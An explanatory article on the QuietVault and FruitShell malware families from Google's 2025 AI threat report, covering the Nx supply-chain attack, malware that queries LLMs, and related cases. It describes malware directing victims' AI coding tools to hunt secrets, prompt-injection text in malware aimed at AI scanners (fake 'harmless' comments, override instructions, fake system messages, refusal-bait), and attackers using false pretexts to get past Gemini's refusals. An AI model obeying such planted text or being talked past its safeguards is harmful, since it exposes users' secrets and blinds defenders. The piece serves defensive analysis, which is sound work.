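# QuietVault and FruitShell, two malware families in Google's November 2025 AI threat report

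## What Google reported in November 2025

QuietVault and FruitShell are malware families, each a set of malicious programs that share code and that analysts track under one name. Both names come from the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report on how hackers use artificial intelligence that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published on 5 November 2025. GTIG is the Google team that tracks hackers, including government spies and ordinary criminals. In its previous survey, from January 2025, it had found attackers using AI mostly to do routine work faster. By November, GTIG wrote, they were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The latest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is dated 16 November 2026.

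The AI in nearly all of this is a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text or code in response to a written instruction called a prompt. Most people type prompts into a chat window, but a program can also send them through an API, an interface that a company provides so other software can use its service. The program usually has to include an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Many legitimate apps work this way, and malware can too.

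GTIG listed five malware families that it thought used AI in new ways. QuietVault is a credential stealer that targets tokens for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code packages. A token is a secret string that lets its holder act as a user of a service. FruitShell is a reverse shell, a program that connects from a victim's computer to an attacker, who can then run commands on it. The other three, PromptFlux, PromptSteal and PromptLock, got most of the attention.

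### Four things that "AI malware" can mean

The Axios story *AI-powered malware is here*, published on the day of the release, has a headline typical of the coverage, though the article itself is more careful. The phrase "AI-powered malware" is too broad, because it covers at least four different things that call for different defences.

An attacker can have an LLM write malware that contains no AI itself and runs like any other program. A likely example is FunkSec, ransomware that locks up a victim's files and demands payment. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports seven builds of FunkSec in six days and treats that pace as a sign of AI-assisted coding. GTIG's *AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes CanFail, in which a model added harmless filler code and left comments marking the blocks that were never used.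 None of the five families on the November 2025 list was included because an LLM wrote its code.

Malware can also query a model while it runs. Such a program carries prompts in place of some of its malicious code, sends them to an LLM and executes whatever comes back. PromptFlux, PromptSteal and PromptLock all work this way. A scanner that looks for known malicious code in the file may find little to match, because the model has not generated that code yet. But the program needs a working connection to a model, usually with a key, and the key and prompts are stored in the file, where anyone can find them. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, in *LABScon25 Replay*, a conference talk from the security company SentinelOne, called this a fundamental flaw in most such malware and based a search method on it.

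QuietVault passes a prompt to command-line AI tools it finds on the victim's machine and uses them to look for more secrets. Many programmers now have such tools, which include Claude Code and Gemini CLI. They run in a text terminal and can read files and run commands. The attacker does not have to supply a model because the installed tools already provide access to one.

FruitShell contains text meant to get it past security products that use LLMs to read suspicious code. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone places text in data so that an AI system reading the data treats it as an instruction. GTIG does not report that FruitShell itself calls a language model, so "AI-powered" is the wrong term for it.

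These categories overlap somewhat. QuietVault could be grouped with PromptSteal because a model runs during the attack, but the two differ in whose AI tool they use. Other analysts divide the field differently. Paganini (2025) reported in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that SentinelLABS, SentinelOne's research arm, also counts fake AI apps used as bait, attacks on applications that contain an LLM, and the use of a chatbot as a hacker's assistant. The four-way split is enough for the five families on GTIG's list.

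| Family | Type of program | Where AI comes in | GTIG's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuietVault | Credential stealer | Runs AI tools already on the victim's machine | Observed in operations |
| FruitShell | Reverse shell | Carries text meant to mislead AI inspectors | Observed in operations |
| PromptSteal | Data miner | Queries a Qwen model while running | Observed in operations |
| PromptFlux | Dropper | Queries Gemini while running | Experimental |
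| PromptLock | Ransomware | Queries an open OpenAI model while running | Experimental |

"Observed in operations" is a thin label. For QuietVault and FruitShell, GTIG attached no date, victim or attacker to it.

### The three families that query a model

PromptFlux is a dropper (a program that installs other software on a computer) written in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. GTIG identified it in early June 2025. According to Axios, the team was searching uploads to VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with many antivirus products, for code that called Gemini, Google's LLM.

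PromptFlux opens a decoy installer while a module called "Thinking Robot" periodically contacts Gemini, using an API key stored in the script, and requests new code for evading antivirus software. The program's text is meant to keep changing so that scanners that recognise an earlier copy miss the current one. Another version has Gemini rewrite the entire script every hour while keeping the decoy, the key and the rewriting routine, so that each copy can produce the next one. PromptFlux also tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders.

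In the version of PromptFlux with Thinking Robot, the developer had disabled the function that would replace the old code with the new, so the script only saved Gemini's answers to a log. Other features were incomplete, and the program limited the number of calls to Gemini. GTIG concluded that PromptFlux was still in development or testing and that, as it stood, it showed no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. PromptFlux is therefore evidence only of an attempt to create self-rewriting malware. The filenames suggested a financial motive, but GTIG could not tie the program to any known group.

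PromptSteal has been used against real targets. It poses as an image generator and asks the user a series of questions about the picture they want. Meanwhile, it contacts Hugging Face, a platform that hosts openly available AI models, and asks Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for Windows commands that gather information about the computer and copy documents out of the user's folders. PromptSteal runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to a server that the attackers control. GTIG thinks the attackers likely used stolen API tokens to access Hugging Face.

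GTIG attributes PromptSteal to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, and dates its own sighting to June 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, called the program LameHug. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hackers' tools and methods, lists the two as the same software. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice of 28 July from the government service that CERT-UA belongs to, the attackers posed as a ministry representative and emailed an attachment to Ukrainian executive bodies from a compromised account. CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 only "with moderate confidence", a qualification that GTIG left out.

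PromptSteal used a language model to translate a few set requests into Windows commands. According to Paganini, those requests are fixed text inside the program. They include listing the hardware and copying documents, which data-stealing malware has long done. Axios wrote that hackers could interact with PromptSteal through prompts, much as one queries a chatbot, which could give the impression that the model did more.

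PromptLock, one of the five, was a research prototype from New York University. In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, after finding samples on VirusTotal. The program used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to write scripts as it ran that searched a computer's files, copied some out and encrypted others. *Ransomware 3.0*, by Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), had described a prototype that closely resembled it, and after the group got in touch, the university confirmed that the code was theirs. Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the paper, explained in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing, and ESET found it there without knowing where it came from.

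The prototype attacks in four stages: it surveys the computer, picks out sensitive files, acts on them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. At each stage, one prompt has the model write code, and another has it check whether the code worked and send corrections if it did not. No human takes part once the program starts. Raz and colleagues tested the prototype in settings representing a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They found that openly available models could produce working parts of an attack and keep the loop going. They assumed the attacker was already inside the machine, and left out both spread between computers and evasion of security software.

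ESET told CyberScoop when it announced PromptLock that the code looked unfinished or like a proof of concept, and its own post notes that nobody had seen it in an actual attack. *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, from New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon, therefore somewhat overstates ESET's error when it says the company at first mistook the prototype for an active threat. ESET was, however, too quick to call it "ransomware", a word that most readers take to mean a crime. Two months later, GTIG included PromptLock in its table of five malware families and marked it as experimental and as a proof of concept. The table does not mention the university or that PromptLock was the work of academics with public research grants.

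### What was first, and for whom

GTIG's report opens with the finding that, for the first time, it had identified malware that uses LLMs during execution, and names PromptFlux and PromptSteal as examples. The claim is narrower when read alongside the status column. PromptFlux was experimental and PromptLock was a university prototype, so PromptSteal was the only family that both queried a model the attackers had chosen and appeared in a real operation. The most striking ability GTIG described, using a model to disguise the malware's own code, belongs to PromptFlux, which could not yet break into any system.

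GTIG reported that QuietVault and FruitShell were both in use, but did not include either in its key findings. Each has a single row in the table, a few sentences long.

Google's wording also varied across the pieces it published that day. GTIG wrote that attackers were "deploying" AI-enabled malware. In the companion piece *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025), the vice-president in charge of Google's threat intelligence, wrote that they were "experimenting with deploying" it, and the short public announcement from Google (2025) also described experiments. The softer wording fits the evidence better, and GTIG itself called this kind of malware "still nascent" a few lines below its headline.

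GTIG's use of the word "first" is open to question. In September 2025, some weeks before GTIG's report, SentinelLABS presented MalTerminal, a program that has OpenAI's GPT-4 write the code for either ransomware or a reverse shell, depending on the operator's choice. The Hacker News reported that MalTerminal calls an interface that OpenAI deprecated in early November 2023, which suggests that the program was written before then. That would make it about a year and a half older than GTIG's first sighting of PromptFlux. The date is an inference from one detail, and SentinelLABS describes it only as "likely".

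Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS found MalTerminal by searching a year of VirusTotal uploads for the text patterns that mark an AI company's API keys. The search returned more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by accident. The researchers then looked for prompts in the files and used a small LLM to judge which of them had a malicious purpose. MalTerminal had been in a public collection before anyone searched this way, and older programs may still be undiscovered, so any claim about which was "first" is tentative. Raz and colleagues mention another forerunner, BlackMamba, a demonstration program that had an AI model write code while it ran to record a victim's keystrokes.

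Nobody has found evidence that MalTerminal was used in an attack, and it may have been a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security testing. It therefore doesn't contradict GTIG's narrower claim that APT28's use of PromptSteal was the first time GTIG had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation. MITRE ATT&CK's entry calls LameHug the first known malware to build AI directly into its workflow, which is too broad a claim unless "malware" means only programs that someone has used on a victim.

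### The rest of the report

Most of GTIG's report is about people using chatbots. The evidence for this part is different because Google can see what users type into Gemini. GTIG could therefore follow hackers as they worked, but only those who used Gemini.

Groups that GTIG ties to the governments of North Korea, Iran and China used Gemini at every stage of an attack, from studying targets to getting stolen data out. One suspected Chinese group used it for help with systems it did not know well, such as cloud servers. A North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency used it to write Spanish-language excuses for missing meetings. The Iranian group APT42 tried to build a tool that would turn plain-language questions into database searches over personal data, for example to find the owner of a phone number or track a person's travel. When Gemini refused to help, some attackers gave a false reason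 for their request and then got the help they wanted.

GTIG notes that several of these cases resemble what it found in January, when attackers used Gemini for productivity and gained no new capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with its opening claim of a shift. Any shift was limited to a handful of malware samples, while day-to-day use by state-backed groups had broadened but otherwise changed little.

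The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, better known as MuddyWater, had moved from using public hacking tools to writing its own. It asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the encryption key and the internet address of the server the group used to control its malware. Google used both to disrupt the campaign.

GTIG also followed English- and Russian-language criminal forums and judged that the market in illicit AI tools had matured during 2025. Sellers offered packages covering several stages of an attack, and they advertised nearly every notable product as an aid to phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware. Pricing resembled that of ordinary software, with free versions that carried advertisements and subscriptions for better features. The forum advertisements are evidence of what sellers promise and presumably of what buyers want, but not of how well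 the products work.

GTIG reported little about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. Operators used Gemini to do research, translate text and draft articles, and they tried to automate parts of their work. GTIG did not find the resulting articles in circulation and saw no breakthrough.

In nearly every case, Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved, then used what it had learned to improve Gemini and the classifiers that screen requests to it. This is effective against PromptFlux, which needs a Gemini key to rewrite its code. It is much less effective against malware that relies on another provider's model, and it has no effect on a model that attackers have downloaded and run themselves. Billy Leonard, a technical lead at GTIG, raised this problem when Axios asked him about PromptSteal. He said Google can add safeguards to Gemini, but hackers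 who download an open model may be able to turn down that model's safeguards.

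## How QuietVault stole developers' credentials

QuietVault reached its victims through Nx, a free tool that JavaScript programmers use to build and test large projects. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the account of the attack from the company behind Nx, reports about six million installs a week. GTIG's November report doesn't mention Nx, but Google Cloud's later *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) identifies QuietVault as the code that attackers inserted into Nx in August 2025. Outside researchers had by then analyzed the attack under the name s1ngularity, and most of the public detail on QuietVault comes from them.

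### How the attacker got into Nx

The Nx team keeps its code on GitHub, where it uses automated jobs called workflows for routine tasks. Anyone can propose a change to the code by opening a pull request. On 21 August, the team added a workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. It pasted each title into a command without cleaning it first, so a stranger could make the workflow run commands by putting them in a title. The workflow also had permission to change the project, which jobs started by outsiders normally lack.

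According to Nx's security advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces, someone pointed out the flaw on X that same evening. The Nx team removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but copies remained in old branches, and a pull request aimed at an old branch runs the old copy. Nx believes an attacker opened such a pull request on 24 August. The commands in its title started the separate workflow that publishes Nx's releases, with an altered script that sent Nx's npm publishing token to the attacker.

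The attacker could now publish to npm directly. The first poisoned version appeared at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August, and within about two hours there were eight such versions of the main package. npm removed them at 10:44 pm. Google Cloud dates the injection of QuietVault to 24 August, which is when the attacker stole the token, but nobody could have installed a poisoned package until two days later.

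Nx says the exposure lasted four hours. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity in *s1ngularity*, says it lasted five hours and 20 minutes, apparently counting until Nx revoked the compromised access. Both figures leave out two companion packages, which stayed on npm until 6:20 the next morning, almost twelve hours after they were published.

Recent genuine releases of Nx included a signed record showing where they came from, but npm installed the poisoned releases even though they lacked one.

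### What ordinary code took

An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as installation finishes. The poisoned packages used one to start QuietVault, so victims didn't have to open Nx. Some had not even knowingly installed it. Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, downloaded the latest copy of Nx whenever it started, to check the version number, so opening the editor while a poisoned version was the latest was enough to run the malware. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, found that infections on developers' machines often came through this extension, and that QuietVault had also run on automated build systems.

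QuietVault quit immediately on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it copied the environment variables (settings that programs read when they start, where developers often keep keys) and the npm settings file, which can contain tokens. To get the GitHub token, it ran GitHub's command-line tool, which can print the logged-in user's token, and all of these steps were possible without AI. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked secrets, reported that 85% of the infected systems were Macs.

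QuietVault then used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account and upload everything there. It encoded the data only with base64, which anyone can reverse. Wiz thinks the attacker uploaded to GitHub to avoid setting up their own server, which could have exposed them. Anyone could read the stolen data for about eight hours, until GitHub disabled the repositories on the morning of 27 August. If QuietVault found no GitHub token, it had nowhere to upload the secrets it had gathered, so they stayed on the machine.

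QuietVault also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. This is odd for malware that steals credentials, since it alerts the victim that something is wrong.

### The request to the victim's own AI tools

QuietVault looked for three command-line AI tools: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it launched the tool with permission requests turned off and prompted it to search the computer for files likely to hold secrets and save a list of their locations. QuietVault used conventional code for the upload.

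The AI's role was therefore to search for files. In the earliest version, the request listed which folders to search and which file name patterns to match, so a few lines of ordinary code could have done the same.

The attacker changed the request to the AI tools during the evening, and Wiz's follow-up analysis, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, identifies three versions. The first asked for cryptocurrency wallets and keys. The later ones asked for broader classes of text and settings files and gave the AI a role to play. Wiz found that one of these roles led tools to refuse the request.

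McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, from the security company Safety, examined 11 of the 19 poisoned versions across all the Nx packages and found at least four wordings of the request. The extra one is probably real, since Nx's advisory also reproduces it. McCarty also ran the requests a few times on a single test Mac, and the results conflict with Wiz's about which wording the tools refused. Some of the later wordings failed so often that McCarty doubts the attacker tested them before publishing.

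Kurmi called this the first known case of attackers using developers' AI assistants as tools in a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. Someone had tried something very similar about six weeks earlier. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that a hacker had added text to Amazon's Q extension for VS Code instructing an AI agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater". According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker submitted the pull request on 13 July, the tainted version was released on 17 July, and the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times over its lifetime.

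Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traced the breach to a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. The hacker used the token to add the code, and Amazon's release process shipped it automatically, but a syntax error stopped the code from working. According to the vulnerability record given in stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* (2025), the code was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line tool.

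QuietVault works the same way. A trusted update delivers a script, which passes instructions to an AI tool that the developer has already installed and logged in to. The Nx attack is better described as the first known case of this method running on victims' machines. Both attackers also got in through automated GitHub processes that had excessive permissions.

### How often the AI step worked

QuietVault published the data it stole, so researchers could measure how well it worked, which is rare for malware. The secrets of over 1,700 users became public. Wiz collected the leaked data of more than a thousand of them and considers this sample representative.

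About half of the victims had at least one of the three AI tools, and most of those had Claude. Roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Many of the tools then failed because of problems such as an account with no credit left, a login error, or a version of Claude that still required the user to approve the setting that skips permission prompts.

Almost a quarter of the interactions with Claude ended in a refusal. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its interactions failed because by default it could work only inside the current project's folder. In many other runs, regardless of the tool, the search covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

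Overall, the AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz does not define a case, but it found AI-selected files in 250 cases, affecting 225 users, out of a sample of more than a thousand. That is consistent with a fraction of all victims, not only those who had an AI tool. If so, somewhat under half of the victims who had an AI tool lost files through it.

GitGuardian's figures, published two days after the attack, were lower than Wiz's. It found an AI tool on 33% of infected systems. QuietVault tried to use one on 366 systems, and 95 of them (26%) produced the requested list, which implies success on about 9% of all infected systems. GitGuardian suggested that many of the failures were refusals, but Wiz's breakdown shows that folder limits and broken configurations also caused failures. Nobody has reconciled the two sets of figures.

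Wiz found more than 20,000 files that the AI tools had picked out, but these contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. That is less than 5% of the more than 2,000 unique verified secrets that the whole attack leaked. Wiz saw no successful theft of anything related to cryptocurrency, the original target.

This is only a rough estimate. Wiz does not explain whether "valid" and "verified" refer to the same test, or whether the larger total includes the secrets from the AI-selected files. The two counts may also cover different sets of victims. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets, of which about 1,100 still worked. If those working secrets are the right comparison, the AI step's share could be as high as 9%. On either calculation, ordinary code took at least nine-tenths of the useful secrets.

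These rates describe the AI tools of August 2025. Newer tools might refuse more often, or search much better when they do not refuse.

### What the stolen tokens opened

All of the 1,700 or more exposed users lost at least a GitHub token, because QuietVault needed one to create the public repository. On 28 August someone began using those tokens to log in as the victims, rename their private repositories and make them public. Wiz counted at least 480 compromised accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and over 6,700 exposed repositories, more than 700 of them from one organisation. In a further attack on 31 August, two hijacked accounts were used to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

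GitGuardian's count for the wave of 28 August is much higher, at 10,767 repositories. It found 82,901 secrets in them, including 11,168 that still worked, about ten times as many working secrets as QuietVault's initial theft produced. Most of the damage in this attack came from people keeping passwords and keys in private code, where a stolen GitHub token was enough to reach them.

Revoking the tokens quickly would have prevented much of the harm. GitHub took down the repositories of stolen data on the morning of 27 August, but anyone who had already downloaded the data could still use the tokens in it. Wiz tested them a day later and almost 90% were valid. On the evening of 29 August, after the main run of exposures had finished, almost 80% still were. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and the share fell to about 5%. When Wiz published its follow-up, nearly 100 of the leaked npm tokens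 (over 40%) still worked, and each might have let an attacker poison another package.

One problem was that the evidence was in employees' personal GitHub accounts, where their employers' security teams had no view of it. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected.

Google Cloud describes a case from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, involving an unnamed company. When an employee opened a code editor with the Nx Console extension, the extension fetched the poisoned package, and QuietVault stole the employee's GitHub token and published it. Later that day, an unknown group used the token to look around the company's GitHub account.

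Two days after the infection, a group that GTIG tracks as UNC6426 ran a tool that extracts secrets from automated build systems and got the credentials of a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. The company had set up its Amazon cloud to trust jobs from its GitHub account, a common arrangement that avoids storing a permanent password. On the third day, UNC6426 used the service account to exploit that trust and get temporary credentials for a role that deployed the company's software.

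The deployment role had far more permissions than it needed, including permission to create new roles. UNC6426 created one with full administrator rights. The group had gone from a developer's stolen token to control of the company's Amazon cloud in less than 72 hours. It read stored files, shut down live servers and databases, decrypted application keys and made all of the company's internal GitHub repositories public. The company noticed on the third day and quickly shut the attackers out.

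No step in this attack is known to have depended on AI. QuietVault called the AI tool on the employee's computer "to attempt to perform enumeration", Google writes, meaning to try to list files. Google does not report that the attempt found anything or that UNC6426 used anything it found. Ordinary code obtained the token, and every later step relied on conventional hacking tools and careless permissions. Google's executive summary nevertheless describes attackers using LLMs to automate credential theft and move from the developer's machine to full control of the cloud. Its detailed account supports the claim that they attempted to use AI in the theft, but gives no sign that AI played any part in the move to the cloud.

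### What Nx and Google advised

Nx first had to fix its own security. According to Strumpflohner, it stopped using npm tokens for publishing, and npm now accepts releases only from Nx's approved workflow, so there is no long-lived token to steal. A person must approve each release using two-factor authentication. Nx staff must also approve any workflow that an outside contributor's pull request would start, and Nx Console no longer downloads the latest version of Nx to check its version number.

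Victims had to assume that everything on the machine had leaked. Nx told them to look for the tell-tale repository in their accounts, replace all their tokens and passwords, clear the cached copies of the package and remove the shutdown command. For GitHub, it told them to revoke the command-line tool's access and log in again, because the old token would keep working until they did.

For the longer term, Nx and Google both recommend keeping fewer secrets in plain text on developers' machines and moving the rest into an encrypted store. This would have left less for the AI search to find, and it is still sound advice. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Shai-Hulud, a later credential-stealing worm, scans 469 locations for secrets, including the settings of AI tools. An encrypted store may not have protected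 the GitHub token, though, because QuietVault obtained it by running GitHub's own tool. A tool that can unlock the store for its user can also unlock it for malware running as that user.

Google's other recommendations would have done more against UNC6426. Google advises making tokens short-lived and limiting their access to the repositories they are for. A deployment role that only updates existing systems should not be able to create administrators, and anyone who needs that power should have to request it for a limited time. Google also suggests using package managers that block installation scripts, which would have stopped QuietVault before it ran.

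Only a small part of the advice is about AI. Google wants companies to keep a list of approved AI tools, run them in restricted environments and monitor their logs as closely as they monitor logs from administrators' command-line tools. An AI assistant that suddenly lists sensitive files should trigger an alert.

StepSecurity, where Kurmi works, offers a check that blocks any package version less than two days old from entering a project's code. npm had removed every malicious Nx package within twelve hours, so the check would have kept them out of projects that used it. The check would not have helped people who got QuietVault through Nx Console, because the extension fetched the newest version automatically.

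## How FruitShell tried to mislead AI security tools

FruitShell contains text meant for the AI tools that defenders might use to inspect it, whereas QuietVault tried to use an AI tool on the victim's computer. According to GTIG, FruitShell is a publicly available reverse shell written in PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows.

GTIG did not identify the attackers or their victims, and it did not disclose the text of FruitShell's built-in prompts or whether they ever misled a security product. FruitShell is publicly available, so whoever used it may not have written it. According to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, the reported use of PromptSteal and FruitShell established AI as "a core component of the modern attack chain". FruitShell doesn't support that claim, because the only AI involved would be the defender's.

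### The comment at the top of the script

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a later analysis from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, includes the missing text of FruitShell's prompts. They are a two-line comment at the top of the script. A comment is a note for readers of the code, and the computer skips it when running the program. This one is addressed to AI systems and describes the script as a harmless mathematical exercise that needs no analysis, but the script contains no such exercise. The rest is a simple reverse shell whose variables are named after fruits, which is presumably where GTIG got the name.

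Fetterman considers FruitShell the first malware of this type, and the filename of a public copy suggests that it dates from January 2025. In the 15 months after FruitShell first appeared on VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. None was a version of FruitShell. The actors had reused only the comment, and one of them put it in an advanced collection of scripts that Talos tracks as RozeShell.

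The copying is weak evidence that the comment works. Adding it takes seconds and cannot break the program, so an attacker has little reason to leave it out even if it almost never helps.

### How a file can mislead the model reading it

Analysing malware is slow, repetitive work, and much of it is working out what a program does without its source code. LLMs can speed this up. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how analysts first used them to explain pieces of code, then connected them to analysis software so that a model could work through a sample by itself. Some of these setups also let the model run commands.

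A typical automated system extracts the readable text from a suspicious file and sends it to a model together with a question, such as whether the file is malicious. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes the lack of a dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content as an architectural weakness of today's LLMs. This weakness makes prompt injection possible.

AI analysis of a file can go wrong in two ways, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026). The model may accept the file's description of itself and report that the file is clean. Or it may refuse to analyse the file because something in it triggers the model's safety filters. A badly designed system may then let the file through because the model reported no problem.

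Attackers have also tried to overload the model with text. ESET cites an npm package whose main file repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code began, apparently to use up the amount of text the model could consider at once so that it wouldn't properly examine the code.

If a model can run commands, text in a sample might also cause it to do something harmful on the analyst's machine. FruitShell's comment only tries to discourage analysis.

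### Why other defences still work

The comment has no effect on a scanner that doesn't use a language model. A signature scanner looks for patterns from known malware, and adding a comment at the top of a file leaves those patterns intact. The comment changes the file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from the whole file, but so would any other edit. Behavioural detection watches what a program does when it runs, and FruitShell still has to open a connection and carry out the attacker's commands.

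Socket, a company that looks for malicious code packages, made the same point about a later case. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* quotes Socket's researchers as saying that the injected text was "not a magical bypass against static detection", which examines a file without running it. They saw it as a practical trick against naive systems that use an LLM as the first check.

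The text can even make the malware easier to detect. Malware developers normally encrypt or scramble anything suspicious, but a model has to be able to read this text, so Fetterman argues that it must always appear in plain form, where it can always be detected. Talos searches for such text, and its collection has 84 samples from four malware families, including FruitShell, gathered between January 2025 and July 2026. A match isn't proof of malice, since a researcher's test file could contain the same words, but developers of ordinary software have little reason to include a message telling an AI scanner that it is harmless.

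### How well the text works

The best general figure comes from Fetterman, who reports that the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This is not a success rate for FruitShell, whose comment is among the simplest examples. An attacker could not depend on that rate, but it is far too high for a security system in which the model makes the final decision.

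There is less evidence from individual cases. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal that its author had apparently named Skynet. It checked whether it was running in an analyst's test environment, read files that included a private login key, and set up a connection through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It also contained instructions for any AI model to disregard its earlier instructions, take on a different role and report that it had found no malware.

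Check Point Research tested this passage on only two models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI. Both kept analysing the code and did not give the false report. The passage was crude enough that Check Point questioned whether the author had meant it seriously. Skynet also looked half-finished, because it displayed on the screen the files it had read instead of sending them to anyone.

Check Point called Skynet the first attempted proof of concept for this kind of attack, though FruitShell now appears to be older. Check Point also predicted many more attempts, just as malware authors had developed hundreds of ways to evade sandboxes, the isolated environments in which analysts run suspicious programs. Talos's collection suggests that attempts have increased as predicted, but not yet to that scale.

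#### Text meant to provoke a refusal

A year after Skynet, attackers tried to exploit AI models' safety rules. Hades, a member of the Shai-Hulud family of credential stealers, appeared in June 2026 in poisoned packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Many of the packages were tools for bioinformatics or AI. The malicious file began with a long comment containing fake system instructions and a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons.

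The attackers presumably wanted a model to refuse rather than comply, and so to stop before it reached the malicious code. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes Socket's explanation that the comment targets tools that feed the start of a file to a model without clearly marking it as untrusted. The comment might also cause confusion or lead to a verdict before the scanner has reached the payload.

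Accounts of the comment differ. StepSecurity, whose analysis Zscaler cites, found instructions for the model to ignore the code below and certify the package as clean. This is closer to FruitShell's approach than to an attempt to provoke a refusal. The two companies may have described different samples or different parts of one long comment.

The only reported test of the Hades text is informal. According to Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, a user on X asked Anthropic's Fable model to scan the file, and the service paused the chat. Tom's Hardware calls this "by no means scientific" and expects models set up for malware scanning to do better. It also suggests that a developer making a quick check might be told the package is safe. The test doesn't support that, and a developer who saw a paused chat would know the scan hadn't finished.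 The danger is greater in an automated system that has no rule for handling a missing answer.

State-aligned hackers have used the same trick. ESET found a comment requesting nuclear weapons guidance in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install MatchBoil, a program that delivers further malware and that only this group is known to use. ESET, which named the trick GuardBreaker, takes the comment as a sign that the group thought the target's defences might include an AI system. The group might equally have added it as an easy precaution, without knowing what defences the target used.

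#### Fake error messages in macOS.Gaslight

macOS.Gaslight is a backdoor for Apple computers that can steal browser data and a copy of the file in which macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) links it with high confidence to a cluster of North Korean activity, largely because Apple's built-in malware scanner detects it under a family of signatures that SentinelLABS associates with North Korea.

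The program contains 38 fake system messages. They report expired login tokens, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some falsely warn of security flaws. Unlike FruitShell's comment, which makes a false claim about the file, these messages mislead the model about its own working session. They are meant to make an AI agent conclude that it cannot continue and abandon the analysis or cut it short.

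The text in macOS.Gaslight is also formatted more carefully than in the earlier cases. An AI analysis tool may put markers around a sample's contents to show the model where the untrusted data begins and ends. The text imitates such markers, which could lead a model to treat the fake messages as coming from the tool.

SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on any model, so the most elaborate of these attempts has no published result. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* describes only what the attackers designed the text to do, although its headline could suggest that the text worked.

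The roughly 3.5 kilobytes of fake messages in the sample also did not give the malware away, although defenders who look for such plain text can find it easily. Someone uploaded the sample to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and about a month later the site's static engines still did not detect it. Apple's rule did, but it matched the file's hash rather than any text inside.

### Treating the sample as hostile data

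Fetterman recommends building AI malware analysis tools so that they always treat text inside a sample "as evidence, never as instruction", rather than removing AI from the analysis. SentinelLABS gives the same rule for anyone building such tools. Under this rule, a tool would treat a comment declaring a file harmless as evidence that the file is suspicious.

Telling the model to follow the rule is not enough, because the model may still confuse its instructions with the contents of the package it is scanning. Zscaler advises isolating the scanner's instructions so that the package's contents can never become part of them. Limiting what the model can do also helps. Before testing Skynet's text, Check Point Research made sure its model had no access it could use to cause harm.

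Isolation does not prevent refusals, because forbidden subject matter can trigger a safety filter even when the model correctly treats it as data. Zscaler therefore recommends that when the model refuses to analyse a file, the scanner send the file for further examination and never clear it.

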